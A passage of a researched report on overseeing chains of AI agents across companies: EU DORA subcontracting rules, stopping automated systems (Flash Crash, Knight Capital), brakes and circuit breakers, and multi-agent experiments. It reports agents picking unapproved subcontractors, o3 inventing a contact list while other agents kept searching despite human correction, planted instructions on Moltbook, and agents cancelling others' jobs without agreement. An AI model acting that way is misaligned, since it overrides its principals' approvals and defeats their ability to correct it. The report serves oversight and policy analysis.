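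More detailed rules followed in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025), which the Commission adopted in March 2025 and published that July. They apply only to services that support critical or important functions. Before the lender allows subcontracting, it must satisfy itself on several points:

- The fraud-check company can choose suitable subcontractors, identify all of them to the lender and monitor their risks.
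- Each subcontractor gives the lender and its supervisor the same rights of access and inspection as the fraud-check company does.
- The lender has enough staff and expertise of its own to monitor the subcontracted work.
- The lender has assessed what would happen if a subcontractor failed, where the subcontractors are, and whether anything would obstruct an audit.

The lender may use the fraud-check company's assessment of a subcontractor, but this doesn't reduce the lender's responsibility. The lender must also repeat its part of the assessment periodically.

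Access rights therefore extend past the first supplier, and a subcontractor has to accept inspections by a lender it may never have dealt with. In the hiring chain, A has no contract with C and no way to inspect it. The AI Act's written agreements between a provider and its suppliers don't require subcontractors to accept such inspections.

When the fraud-check company plans a material change to its subcontracting, it must tell the lender early enough for the lender to assess the risks. The contract must set a "reasonable notice period", and the company may make the change only after the lender approves it or the period ends without an objection. If the change would create more risk than the lender is willing to accept, the lender must object and ask for modifications.

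The lender may write into the contract a right to leave if the company goes ahead despite an objection, acts without approval before the notice period ends, or subcontracts work that the contract doesn't allow it to subcontract. This right is strong against a company that wants to keep the lender as a customer, but the lender can use it only after the company has broken the rules.

### The article on monitoring that the Commission removed

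The three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets submitted a stricter first draft of these rules in July 2024. Its Article 5 would have required financial firms to monitor the risks from subcontractors along the chain. Linklaters' *Commission rejects DORA subcontracting rules* explains that contracts would have had to allow this monitoring and give the financial firm access to the documents agreed between its supplier and the subcontractors. According to Dillon Eustace's *The European Commission rejects the RTS on subcontracting under DORA*, a firm could have relied on information from its supplier "where appropriate", so the draft didn't require it to monitor every company independently.

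The Commission rejected the draft on 21 January 2025 because it held that the rules on monitoring the subcontracting chain went beyond the authorities' mandate. DORA required the authorities to specify what a financial firm must determine and assess when it allows subcontracting. In an opinion of 7 March, the European Supervisory Authorities (2025) accepted removing those rules but said they still expected firms to follow Article 29 of DORA on complex chains and the rules on recording subcontractors in the register.

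The dispute was therefore about the authorities' legal powers. The Commission didn't argue that monitoring the chain was a bad idea, and the preamble to the final rules says it is "essential" for financial firms to identify the overall chain when it may be long or complex. The final text still has an Article 5, but it covers notice of material changes.

The deletion still weakens the lender's position. The fraud-check company has to monitor its subcontractors and report to the lender, and the lender can inspect the subcontractors. But the rules no longer guarantee that the lender can read the fraud-check company's contracts with them. If a contract lets a subcontractor keep bank statements to improve its software, the lender may not find out unless it thinks to ask.

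### A new subcontractor in the middle of the afternoon

Suppose the lender has approved one document-analysis company, and that company's agent stops responding. The fraud-check agent looks for a replacement by itself.

| Time | Event | What the lender can see |
|---|---|---|
| 15:02 | The approved subcontractor's agent stops responding | The fraud check is taking longer than usual |
| 15:03 | The fraud-check agent finds another company's Agent Card and sends it an applicant's bank statements | Nothing new |
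| 15:04 | The new company's agent finds no sign of forgery | "No fraud found" |
| 15:05 | The lender's agent approves the loan | The approval |
| 17:30 | Staff at the fraud-check company notice the switch | Nothing, until they report it |

By 17:30 the new company may have analysed hundreds of statements. Nobody at the lender or the fraud-check company has examined its security, and it hasn't agreed to let the lender inspect it. If it works in a country that the contract doesn't list, the fraud-check company has broken another rule, because DORA requires the contract to make the supplier give notice before it or its subcontractors change where they process data. That rule applies even to services that don't support a critical or important function.

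The subcontracting rules may not apply to the new company, because DORA covers digital and data services that a company provides through technology "on an ongoing basis". The lender's main contract clearly qualifies, since the fraud-check company checks statements for the lender every day. But if the new company analysed a few statements under its standard terms and promised no further work, the fraud-check company could argue that this wasn't an ongoing service.

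The European Commission has said that firms should read the definition broadly. Its answer, published by the EU's insurance authority (EIOPA) as *DORA030*, makes each financial firm responsible for deciding whether the services it relies on are covered. Regulated financial services generally fall outside the definition, even if they have a technical component. The answer isn't binding and gives no minimum duration.

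The lender probably has the better argument. The definition describes how a company provides its service, and a company whose agent accepts requests at any hour arguably provides one continuously, even if each job takes less than a minute. The replacement also became part of a fraud check that the lender uses every day. On the narrower reading, a supplier could avoid the subcontracting rules by changing subcontractors often enough, which would defeat the purpose of the rules. Either way, the lender remains responsible for its own obligations because it has a contract with the fraud-check company.

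The definition causes more trouble at the first link. Suppose the lender's agent picks a different fraud-check company for each application. If none of them provides an ongoing service, DORA's rules on contracts, audits and exit plans may not apply. The lender would still have general duties to protect its data and control access to it, but a supplier that nobody had examined could face lighter rules than one the lender had used for years.

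### Whether notice periods can work in seconds

If the rules do apply, the fraud-check company can't lawfully switch at 15:03, because the lender has had no notice and no chance to object. Replacing the company that analyses every bank statement is very likely a material change, although the European Commission's rules don't define "material".

The notice period must be reasonable and leave the lender time to assess the risks, but the rules don't set a number of days. In theory, the two firms could agree on one minute and let the lender's agent approve or refuse. The agent could check in that time whether a company appears on a list or holds a security certificate, but it couldn't establish whether the company would survive a cyberattack, or get the company to accept on-site inspections.

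The fraud-check company's contract must also require it to keep the service going if a subcontractor fails. So at 15:02 it has to find a way to continue without using a company that the lender hasn't had a chance to assess.

The solution is a list of subcontractors approved in advance, like the one B needs under data protection law. Under the financial rules, each company on the list must also accept inspections and have tested emergency plans, so a firm would probably keep two or three standbys rather than twenty.

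The notice rules can miss some changes to an approved standby. If its agent moves to a model hosted by a different supplier, that supplier may count as a new subcontractor, in which case the lender should get notice. But if the existing supplier updates the model, the list of companies stays the same, even though the agent may judge forgeries differently. The lender would then have to rely on the duty to report developments that affect performance, or on its own tests. It would be sensible for contracts covering AI agents to require notice of model changes.

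Exit plans need to change in a similar way. A contractual transition period wouldn't have kept Fable 5 available in June 2026, because Anthropic had to obey the US government's order. A lender could have kept running its fraud checks if it had already tested them on a second model, but not if its exit plan assumed several months of cooperation.

### How fast each stop would work

DORA's one requirement for an immediate stop is in Article 9, under which financial firms must design their network connections so that they can cut them "instantaneously" to prevent a problem from spreading. The lender should therefore be able to cut the connection between its agent and the fraud-check agent without asking anyone. Like the recruiter's pause, this stops new requests but doesn't recall work already sent.

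| Stop | Who decides | Speed | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the network connection | The lender | Immediate, if built as Article 9 requires | Checks that the fraud-check company has already accepted |
| Object to a planned subcontractor | The lender | Before the notice period ends | The existing arrangement |
| End the contract | The lender | After any notice period in the contract | The service, during the transition period |
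| Suspend use of a critical supplier | The lender's supervisor | Usually months | The supplier's work for everyone else |

None of these lets the lender halt the subcontractor's agent directly. The right to inspect a company doesn't include a right to switch off its software. The lender could ask for such a right in its contract, for example through a clause requiring the fraud-check company to pass on every A2A cancellation and confirm that the subcontractor has stopped. DORA doesn't expressly require that clause.

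### Supervising the suppliers themselves

A single supplier may serve so many banks that checking it one contract at a time isn't enough. DORA therefore lets the European supervisory authorities designate a technology supplier as critical and oversee it directly. They consider how much damage its failure would do, how many important financial firms depend on it and how easily those firms could replace it.

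The European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical technology suppliers on 18 November 2025. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they first used registers kept by financial firms to work out who depended on whom, then gave the suppliers a chance to respond. The list has 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, data centre operators and telecommunications firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

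One of the three authorities becomes the lead overseer for each supplier. It can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations, including that the supplier not use a particular subcontractor outside the EU. If a supplier withholds information or refuses an inspection, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for at most six months. A supplier with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year would face fines of up to €1 million a day.

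A supplier that merely rejects a recommendation doesn't face these fines. It has 60 days to agree or explain why not, and the overseer can publicise an inadequate explanation. National supervisors can then warn a bank that uses the supplier and hasn't dealt with the risk and, as a last resort, order the bank to suspend the service or end the contract. The authorities' power over the supplier therefore depends largely on their power over the banks that use it.

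The overseers' reach is even weaker outside the EU. Financial firms may use a critical supplier based outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated critical. But the overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the other country's authorities don't object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

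The UK has a similar regime that gives regulators more direct power. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury designates critical third parties, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them. These regulators can order a designated supplier to act or to stop an activity, whereas the EU's overseer can only make recommendations. If a model used by many banks' agents had a dangerous fault, the British regulators could respond faster because they wouldn't have to go through each bank. In January 2026 the British and European authorities signed a memorandum on cooperating in this oversight, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

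Neither regime is meant for a small fraud-check company or for a replacement that its agent finds at short notice. Direct supervision would matter more for the model suppliers behind them. DORA counts indirect reliance through subcontractors, so the authorities could designate a model supplier even if few banks had a contract with it. But the authorities would need to know about that reliance, and an agent that chooses suppliers by itself may not record those suppliers in the registers.

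### What supervisors have said about AI

Dedicated AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI weren't on the EU's list in early December 2026. Business Quarter reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December indicated that such companies would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had shown interest in joining the regime. Under DORA, a supplier can apply for designation, and the authorities then have six months to decide. They announced no timetable for AI developers.

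Two weeks earlier, on 18 November, the European Central Bank had published research on a related danger. It found that banks and asset managers increasingly used AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. The same technology could expose them to shared risks even if they used it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). In the lending example, twenty lenders might use twenty fraud-check companies whose agents all run on one model. If that model missed a new kind of forgery, having separate suppliers would not protect the lenders.

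These statements concern dependence on AI suppliers and don't settle how a supervisor would treat a bank whose agent, or whose supplier's agent, picks a new company without human review. DORA's existing rules suggest that the bank would have to answer for the choice, whether a person or an agent made it.

### What other industries could borrow, and the cost for small firms

Retained responsibility would suit the hiring chain well. If A had to answer for the whole background check, it would have a reason to find out about C, to demand a cancellation process that works and to refuse suppliers that wouldn't provide one. The applicant would also know which company to complain to. Access rights that pass down the chain, advance approval of subcontractors and tested exit plans could go into ordinary contracts without a new law.

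Enforcement is harder to copy. A bank needs a licence, and its supervisor can read its register and order it to drop a supplier. Most employers have no supervisor of that kind. An employer could promise to keep a register of every agent its own agent relies on, but nobody would routinely ask to see it. Without that pressure, a firm may sign a contract that gives it inspection rights and never use them.

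DORA's rules also suit suppliers that a firm chooses slowly and keeps for years. They could cover a chain of agents if people approved the companies in it beforehand, and the chain could still switch between those companies in seconds. The rules are a poor fit for agents that search the web for the best supplier each time. For important work, that may be a reason to restrict such searches rather than relax the rules, because nobody can vet a new supplier in the time an agent takes to choose it.

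The burden would fall unevenly. DORA exempts small and medium-sized insurance brokers. Financial firms with fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in turnover or assets are exempt from several duties, including having a formal strategy on technology suppliers. They can also agree to let an independent auditor, appointed by the supplier, inspect the supplier on their behalf. But they still need a register and the required contract terms, and may have little chance of negotiating those terms with a large model supplier.

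Small suppliers get no matching exemption. Suppose the fraud-check company has eight employees, forty lenders as customers and five subcontractors. If the checks support a critical or important function at every lender, each lender needs inspection rights over each subcontractor, or 200 sets of rights in total. If one lender objects to a new subcontractor, the company may have to keep the old one for that lender alone or lose the contract.

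Lenders could reduce the work by sharing auditors and using standard contract clauses developed by public authorities, which DORA encourages firms to consider. But the fixed cost of contracts, tests and inspections would still favour large suppliers, which can spread it over more customers. Applying such rules to every exchange between agents could push small firms out of the market and leave the rest dependent on fewer suppliers. Reserving the full set of rules for work where a mistake does serious harm would be more reasonable, and DORA does something similar with critical or important functions. The full set would then apply to a hiring decision but not to a request for available interview times.

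## The 2010 Flash Crash and the limits of human response time

A contract can give one company the right to stop another company's agent, but people need time to notice a fault and act on it. Financial markets had this problem long before AI agents, because trading programs from hundreds of firms react to one another faster than anyone can follow. On 6 May 2010, during the Flash Crash, US share indices that were already down over 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. Nugteren cites this as a precedent for interacting AI agents. The crash temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value, although no individual system malfunctioned.

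### How the trading programs reacted to one another

The US regulators for securities (the SEC) and futures (the CFTC) published a joint report that autumn. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of it. The crash began with the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Worries about European government debt had unsettled investors all day, and by 2:30pm New York time the value of waiting orders to buy E-Minis had fallen by 55%.

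At 2:32pm a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further losses. It used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

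High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long, were probably among the first buyers. When they began reselling the contracts, trading volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster. But much of the new volume came from programs trading the same contracts back and forth, and few investors wanted to keep them.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32pm | The fund's program starts selling |
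| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell too, and the E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-Mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling, while prices are rising |
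| About 3:00 | Most share prices are back to normal |

The exchange objected to the report's emphasis on the fund. In its statement, reprinted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it called the sale a legitimate hedge that made up 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. The second figure is a weak defence because the program was designed to keep to about that share, which can still mean a great deal of selling when volume is growing rapidly.

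### A pause of five seconds

In the final moments the E-Mini fell 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. The last six points took five thousandths of a second, according to a letter to regulators from CME Group, which owns the exchange. Nobody could have noticed that drop and stopped trading before it was over. The exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat, buyers returned, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

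The pause worked without anyone finding out whose program was at fault. More than 250 firms and 9,000 user IDs were active in the E-Mini market at the time, according to CME Group testimony. The exchange could stop them all at once because every order went through its computers. The pause worked even though the fund's program kept selling for more than five minutes afterward. In the hiring chain, no company handles every message, so nobody could stop the agents at A, B and C all at once.

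According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well on 6 May but might be too short if major news was moving the market.

### When every firm pauses separately

The market for individual shares had a second crisis, which trading firms' safeguards helped cause. Many firms had set their trading programs to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could assess the situation. The staff then had to consider whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about. Many firms withdrew from the market. Others went back to trading by hand, but could cover only some shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

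Each firm had good reason to pause, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that firms post because they must always offer to buy and sell. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

The exchanges also hadn't coordinated how they slowed trading. The New York Stock Exchange slowed it in shares whose prices moved sharply, but other exchanges didn't have the same mechanism. Regulators hypothesized early on that this mismatch had made the disruption worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*.

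According to the SEC chairman's testimony, the exchanges agreed after the market closed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00pm at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. An investor who had sold at half the earlier price therefore got no relief, and traders complained that the exchanges hadn't explained how they chose the threshold. The exchanges' rules let them reverse trades even between firms that had never dealt with each other directly, but no similar body can recall an email that B's agent has sent to an applicant's manager.

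On 10 June the SEC approved a circuit breaker for shares in the S&P 500. A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that pauses activity when a measurement passes a set limit. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, this one stopped trading in that share on every US market for the next five minutes. CME Group (2010) had been urging regulators to require brief pauses and uniform price limits across all markets.

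### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In the Flash Crash, an exchange stopped hundreds of firms' programs at once. Two years later, staff at the brokerage Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop a single faulty program of their firm's own, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight was installing new software on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to market. A technician missed one, which still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a marker in customers' orders that had once switched on the old program. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, orders with that marker reached the eighth server and restarted the old program. Because of a change made in 2005, the program could no longer register when it had filled an order, so it kept trading.

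Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, at an average of about 1,500 trades a second. The firm lost more than $460 million.

Knight could have found the fault before trading began. An internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old program, starting at about 8:01am, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large holdings building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't display it, and Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders.

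Knight's staff therefore saw a symptom early but spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the system kept trading. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Those servers also held the old program, so they began to malfunction in the same way. Knight had not given its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

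Knight also had a legal duty to prevent this. Under the SEC's market access rule, brokers with direct access to exchanges must have controls designed to block erroneous orders before they reach the market. The rule also covers orders that customers send through a broker's connection, so the broker can't leave the checks to its customers. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

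### Counting the actions before a stop

The damage an agent can do before somebody stops it depends on how fast it acts and how long the stop takes:

**actions before a stop = action rate × (detection time + decision time + transmission time)**

Response time is the sum of detection time, decision time and transmission time. Detection time runs from the start of the fault until somebody notices it. Decision time is how long that person takes to choose a response. Transmission time runs from the decision until the stop takes effect. It can include the time left before an access token expires, if a service accepts the token without checking whether it has been revoked.

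Suppose B's agent takes one action every five seconds. Its overseer takes six minutes to notice a fault and just under four to decide, and the stop command takes ten seconds to reach the agent. The total response time is ten minutes.

| Stage | Time | Actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 minutes | 72 |
| Decision | 3 minutes 50 seconds | 46 |
| Transmission | 10 seconds | 2 |
| **Total** | **10 minutes** | **120** |

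An instant cancellation message would prevent only two of the 120 actions, while an automatic alarm that detected the fault in ten seconds would prevent 70. Rehearsing the decision would also help, and might have helped Knight more than a better alarm.

Stopping an agent takes longer when another company runs it. If A's recruiter notices the fault, she has to reach someone at B, who may want to verify her report before stopping an agent that also serves other customers. If that adds another ten minutes, B's agent takes 240 actions instead of 120.

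The formula assumes a constant rate, so it underestimates the problem when agents start more agents. Suppose every task starts three more after 30 seconds and none after that.

| Time since the first task | New tasks in this round | All tasks so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 3 | 4 |
| 60 seconds | 9 | 13 |
| 90 seconds | 27 | 40 |
| 120 seconds | 81 | 121 |
| 150 seconds | 243 | 364 |

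The sixth round alone has 243 tasks. An overseer who responds after a minute has 13 tasks to deal with, but one who takes two and a half minutes has 364, possibly spread over many companies. Budgets and computing capacity would eventually end such growth, but a company shouldn't rely on running out of money to stop it.

### What each kind of brake costs

Rate limits cap how many actions an agent can take in a given time. If B's agent could take only two actions a minute and a person took ten minutes to respond, the agent could take 20 actions in that time instead of 120. But the limit would also slow the agent on busy days when nothing was wrong. Limiting each agent also doesn't contain tasks that multiply, because 243 agents taking two actions a minute still take 486 a minute in total. A would need a limit for the whole job, and B and C would have to count their actions towards it.

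Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on an agent's actions, its use of tools and the total resources it consumes, but acknowledge that choosing the thresholds is difficult.

**Circuit breakers** detect a problem and respond without waiting for a person. For example, B could have its agent halt if it sends more than 50 emails in ten minutes. But a large new customer could set off a false alarm, and somebody would then have to investigate and restart the work. Reid and colleagues suggest a graduated response, in which software first slows the agents and pauses the whole system only if that fails. For breakers that protect a shared resource, they would keep the trigger secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below it. However, secrecy also makes it harder for an honest company to avoid setting off the breaker by accident.

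**Delays before actions become final** give people time to intervene without reducing the number of actions an agent can prepare. If B's software held every email for 15 minutes, an overseer who could respond within ten minutes could stop a faulty batch before any of it went out. But every legitimate email would also be 15 minutes late, and if A, B and C each added such a delay, a simple check could take 45 minutes longer. Delays also only help if someone is watching during them.

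**Approval before irreversible steps** means the action can't happen until a person agrees. Four hundred applications a week, with three former employers each, would give B's reviewer 1,200 emails to approve, or ten hours' work at 30 seconds an email. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. They suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewer catches. They would reserve human review for actions that are irreversible, unusual or likely to do serious harm.

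The hiring chain could reasonably combine an automatic block on contacting the applicant's current employer, a short delay on other emails, and a limit on the total number of actions per applicant. The reviewer would then see only the exceptions.

### Who could impose brakes without an exchange

Most exchanges between companies' agents don't pass through a central market, so several parties could each impose part of what the CME imposed alone.

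| Who | What it could impose | What it couldn't reach |
|---|---|---|
| The calling firm | Limits and approvals on its own agent; contract terms for its partner | A partner's suppliers, unless the contracts pass the terms on |
| The receiving firm | Limits on incoming requests and on its own agent | Work its customers send elsewhere |
| An online marketplace | Delays, limits and pauses for every agent that trades there | Deals made outside the marketplace |
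| A model supplier | Limits on each customer's requests | Agents that run on other suppliers' models |
| A regulator or legislator | A duty on firms to build these controls | Firms outside its jurisdiction |

The receiving firm is often best placed to act quickly. B can refuse any request from A beyond the hundredth in a minute without knowing why A's agent sent it, much as the CME paused trading without knowing who had caused the fall. Lawmakers could strengthen this control by following the market access rule and making the firm that connects others to a sensitive system responsible for automatic checks at the connection. Such a rule would suit a payment service or a large marketplace better than a small company that checks degree certificates.

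No organisation can halt agents across several platforms at once. Reid and colleagues think the components of such a halt are well understood, since stock markets have circuit breakers and software registries can withdraw faulty releases. But they find that no standards body has brought the operators together. It is also unclear whether an operator that triggered a wide halt would be legally protected against claims from companies whose work it interrupted. Without that protection, an operator might delay its decision until it was certain. Shared monitoring bodies could detect problems sooner, but someone would need the power to act on their warnings.

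Uncoordinated safeguards can create risks of their own, as they did in the share market in 2010. If twenty employers' agents all switch away from a slow background-check company at once, their requests may overwhelm the next company and trigger its own limits.

### Whether language-model agents have caused such a cascade

The examples of market cascades in Reid and colleagues and in Nugteren involve older trading programs or hypothetical agents. Neither source describes a real runaway chain reaction among different firms' language-model agents.

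The nearest case that Reid and colleagues describe comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents running on several companies' models share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When it asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Eventually a person intervened to stop the search.

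One organisation ran the whole experiment, so it could see everything and stop any agent. People also noticed the error long before it ended and tried to correct the agents by telling them about it, but the agents carried on. An overseer who measures her response time to the warning message, rather than to when the agents stop, may underestimate it by days.

The second case is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where researchers found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow. One user made 60 of them. These figures don't measure how many agents obeyed the instructions or passed them on to another company.

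The lack of a documented cascade is only weak evidence that such cascades don't happen. Reid and colleagues note that public databases mostly record failures after they have done visible harm, and that companies have a reputational reason to keep smaller ones private. The simpler explanation for the lack of documented cascades is probably that deliberately connected agents were rare in mid-2026.

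### Where the comparison with trading breaks down

Many agent tasks are much slower than trading. B's agent may send an email in seconds, but the check can't continue until a former employer answers, which may take three days. That gives the recruiter plenty of time to intervene. Many tasks are also reversible. If A's agent ranks an applicant wrongly, the recruiter can correct the ranking before she sends invitations.

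The links between agents are also usually looser than those between trading programs. Trading programs at hundreds of firms reacted to the same prices, so each sale could prompt others within milliseconds. An error in one applicant's background check doesn't prompt other employers' agents to act. If C's agent misreads every certificate from one university, it will affect many applicants by repeating the same error, and one correction at C can stop it. Reid and colleagues also found that many agents that deal with outsiders follow narrow procedures, often with only one agent active at a time.

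These are good reasons not to impose stock-market controls on every exchange between agents, but particular actions still need brakes. A single email from B's agent harmed the applicant who had asked that nobody contact her manager. The action rate hardly matters for that kind of harm, and only a block, a delay or an approval before the email would have helped her.

The Flash Crash is a closer comparison when many agents watch the same prices. Reid and colleagues imagine shoppers' agents that all switch to whichever insurer is cheapest. The insurer raises its price to cope with the surge, so the agents all move to the next one, which does the same. Every agent is following its instructions, and no shopper or insurer can end the cycle alone. A compulsory delay between choosing an insurer and switching to it would slow the cycle enough for people to respond. A marketplace or regulator would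 have to impose the delay on everyone, because an insurer or shopper that adopted it alone would be at a disadvantage while the others kept switching.

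## Experiments on groups of interacting agents

Few failures involving different companies' agents have become public, so most of the evidence on how such groups go wrong comes from experiments. In nearly all of these, one laboratory runs every agent and keeps a full record of its actions. A, B and C would each have only their own logs and would have more trouble tracing the same faults.

### One shared agent or one agent each

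When several people's agents draw on the same budget or calendar, each agent can serve its own user sensibly and still leave the group worse off. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured this with five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 invented scenarios. They compared a coordinator, a single agent that handled everyone's requests, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The resources were too scarce to satisfy every request in full. These are the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message one another:

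| Setting | Measure of success | Coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–16 researchers share an overnight budget for using AI models | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Four developers need fixes merged before a release | Value of merged fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

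Without a way to send messages, the researchers' agents managed only 7%. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5's agents did better without messages.

As teams grew from four researchers to 16, the share of agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%. Agents on the OpenAI and Alibaba models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher overall, though the users whose jobs were stopped did not necessarily benefit.

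The fourth setting is the most relevant to the hiring chain. Personal assistants arranged a group order or booking, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. In at least 94% of the separate agents' runs that ended in an order or booking, the request had been sent to the agent that placed it. But the message had reached that agent's working context in only 47–67% of those runs, because the agent could place the order or booking while messages were still waiting.

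A recruiter's late message to B's agent could go unread in the same way. To address this, Paliskara and colleagues made the ordering software block checkout until the agent had read its messages. When they reran failed Opus 5 cases with this block, the agent honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when they reran them without it. A's contract could require B to put a similar block in front of its email tool.

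Other remedies worked in some settings but not others. Adding a lead agent helped the researchers' teams at every size, but letting only a lead check out made almost no difference to group orders. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions and a few other rules raised the score of Opus 5's team from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's. Paliskara and colleagues accept that a lead may not be available where agents meet in a system nobody designed.

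A, B and C can't adopt the coordinator either, because it would need access to all three firms' files. A, B and C also pass work along a chain, whereas the agents in the experiment competed for a scarce resource. The budget contest is a better model of twenty employers' agents all trying to use B's service on the same morning.

### Why teams check less than a single agent

Agents can also neglect safety when they all work for the same user. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers. They used five Anthropic models, and all the agents in a team ran on the same model.

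One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and it had to treat at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The agents had to choose between missing too many cases and overspending.

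Teams chose to miss more patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. But when the job was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent alone, or by testing the team on a different job. Company A would learn little about the whole hiring chain from separate tests of its own agent and Company B's.

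Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data. When they found that it missed patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Each was following its instructions, since an agent told to write one module isn't supposed to rewrite the others.

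The table shows how much the share of sepsis cases caught rose compared with an ordinary team, averaged across models in a statistical analysis. The last column gives an estimate of how much of each increase came from agents testing the whole program, finding the harm and trying to fix it.

| Arrangement | Improvement, in percentage points | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
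| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 62% |

The manager made one of the eight programmers, the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the whole system. The written specification seems to have worked differently, by making each agent more cautious about its own part.

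The explanation is limited because a Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour from their transcripts, and because on the news task the same behaviour consistently accounted for the gap with only one of the five models. The jobs also forced a choice between safety and low cost, so the gaps might be smaller where a team can have both.

Diffusion of responsibility could easily be worse between companies, since nobody has asked B's agent to consider whether the final ranking is fair. The best remedy, a safety lead, depends on the power to change any file in a shared workspace, including other agents' work, and no firm in the chain has that power. A could assign somebody to test the whole chain with invented applicants, and that person could reject B's reports but couldn't repair C's software. A written specification is easier to adopt between companies, because A's agent can attach one to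 every task it sends.

### Agents with separate owners and private files

A study led by the software company Salesforce comes closer to the conditions of separate firms. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) gave each agent an isolated computing environment, with private documents, credentials and instructions from a different person or organisation. The agents could communicate only by message. The study covers more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, including legal work, auctions and contract negotiations, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

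The researchers found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes noticed a contradiction and carried on anyway. So if C's agent wrongly marks a certificate as genuine, B's and A's agents are likely to accept the finding unless somebody has built a check into the process.

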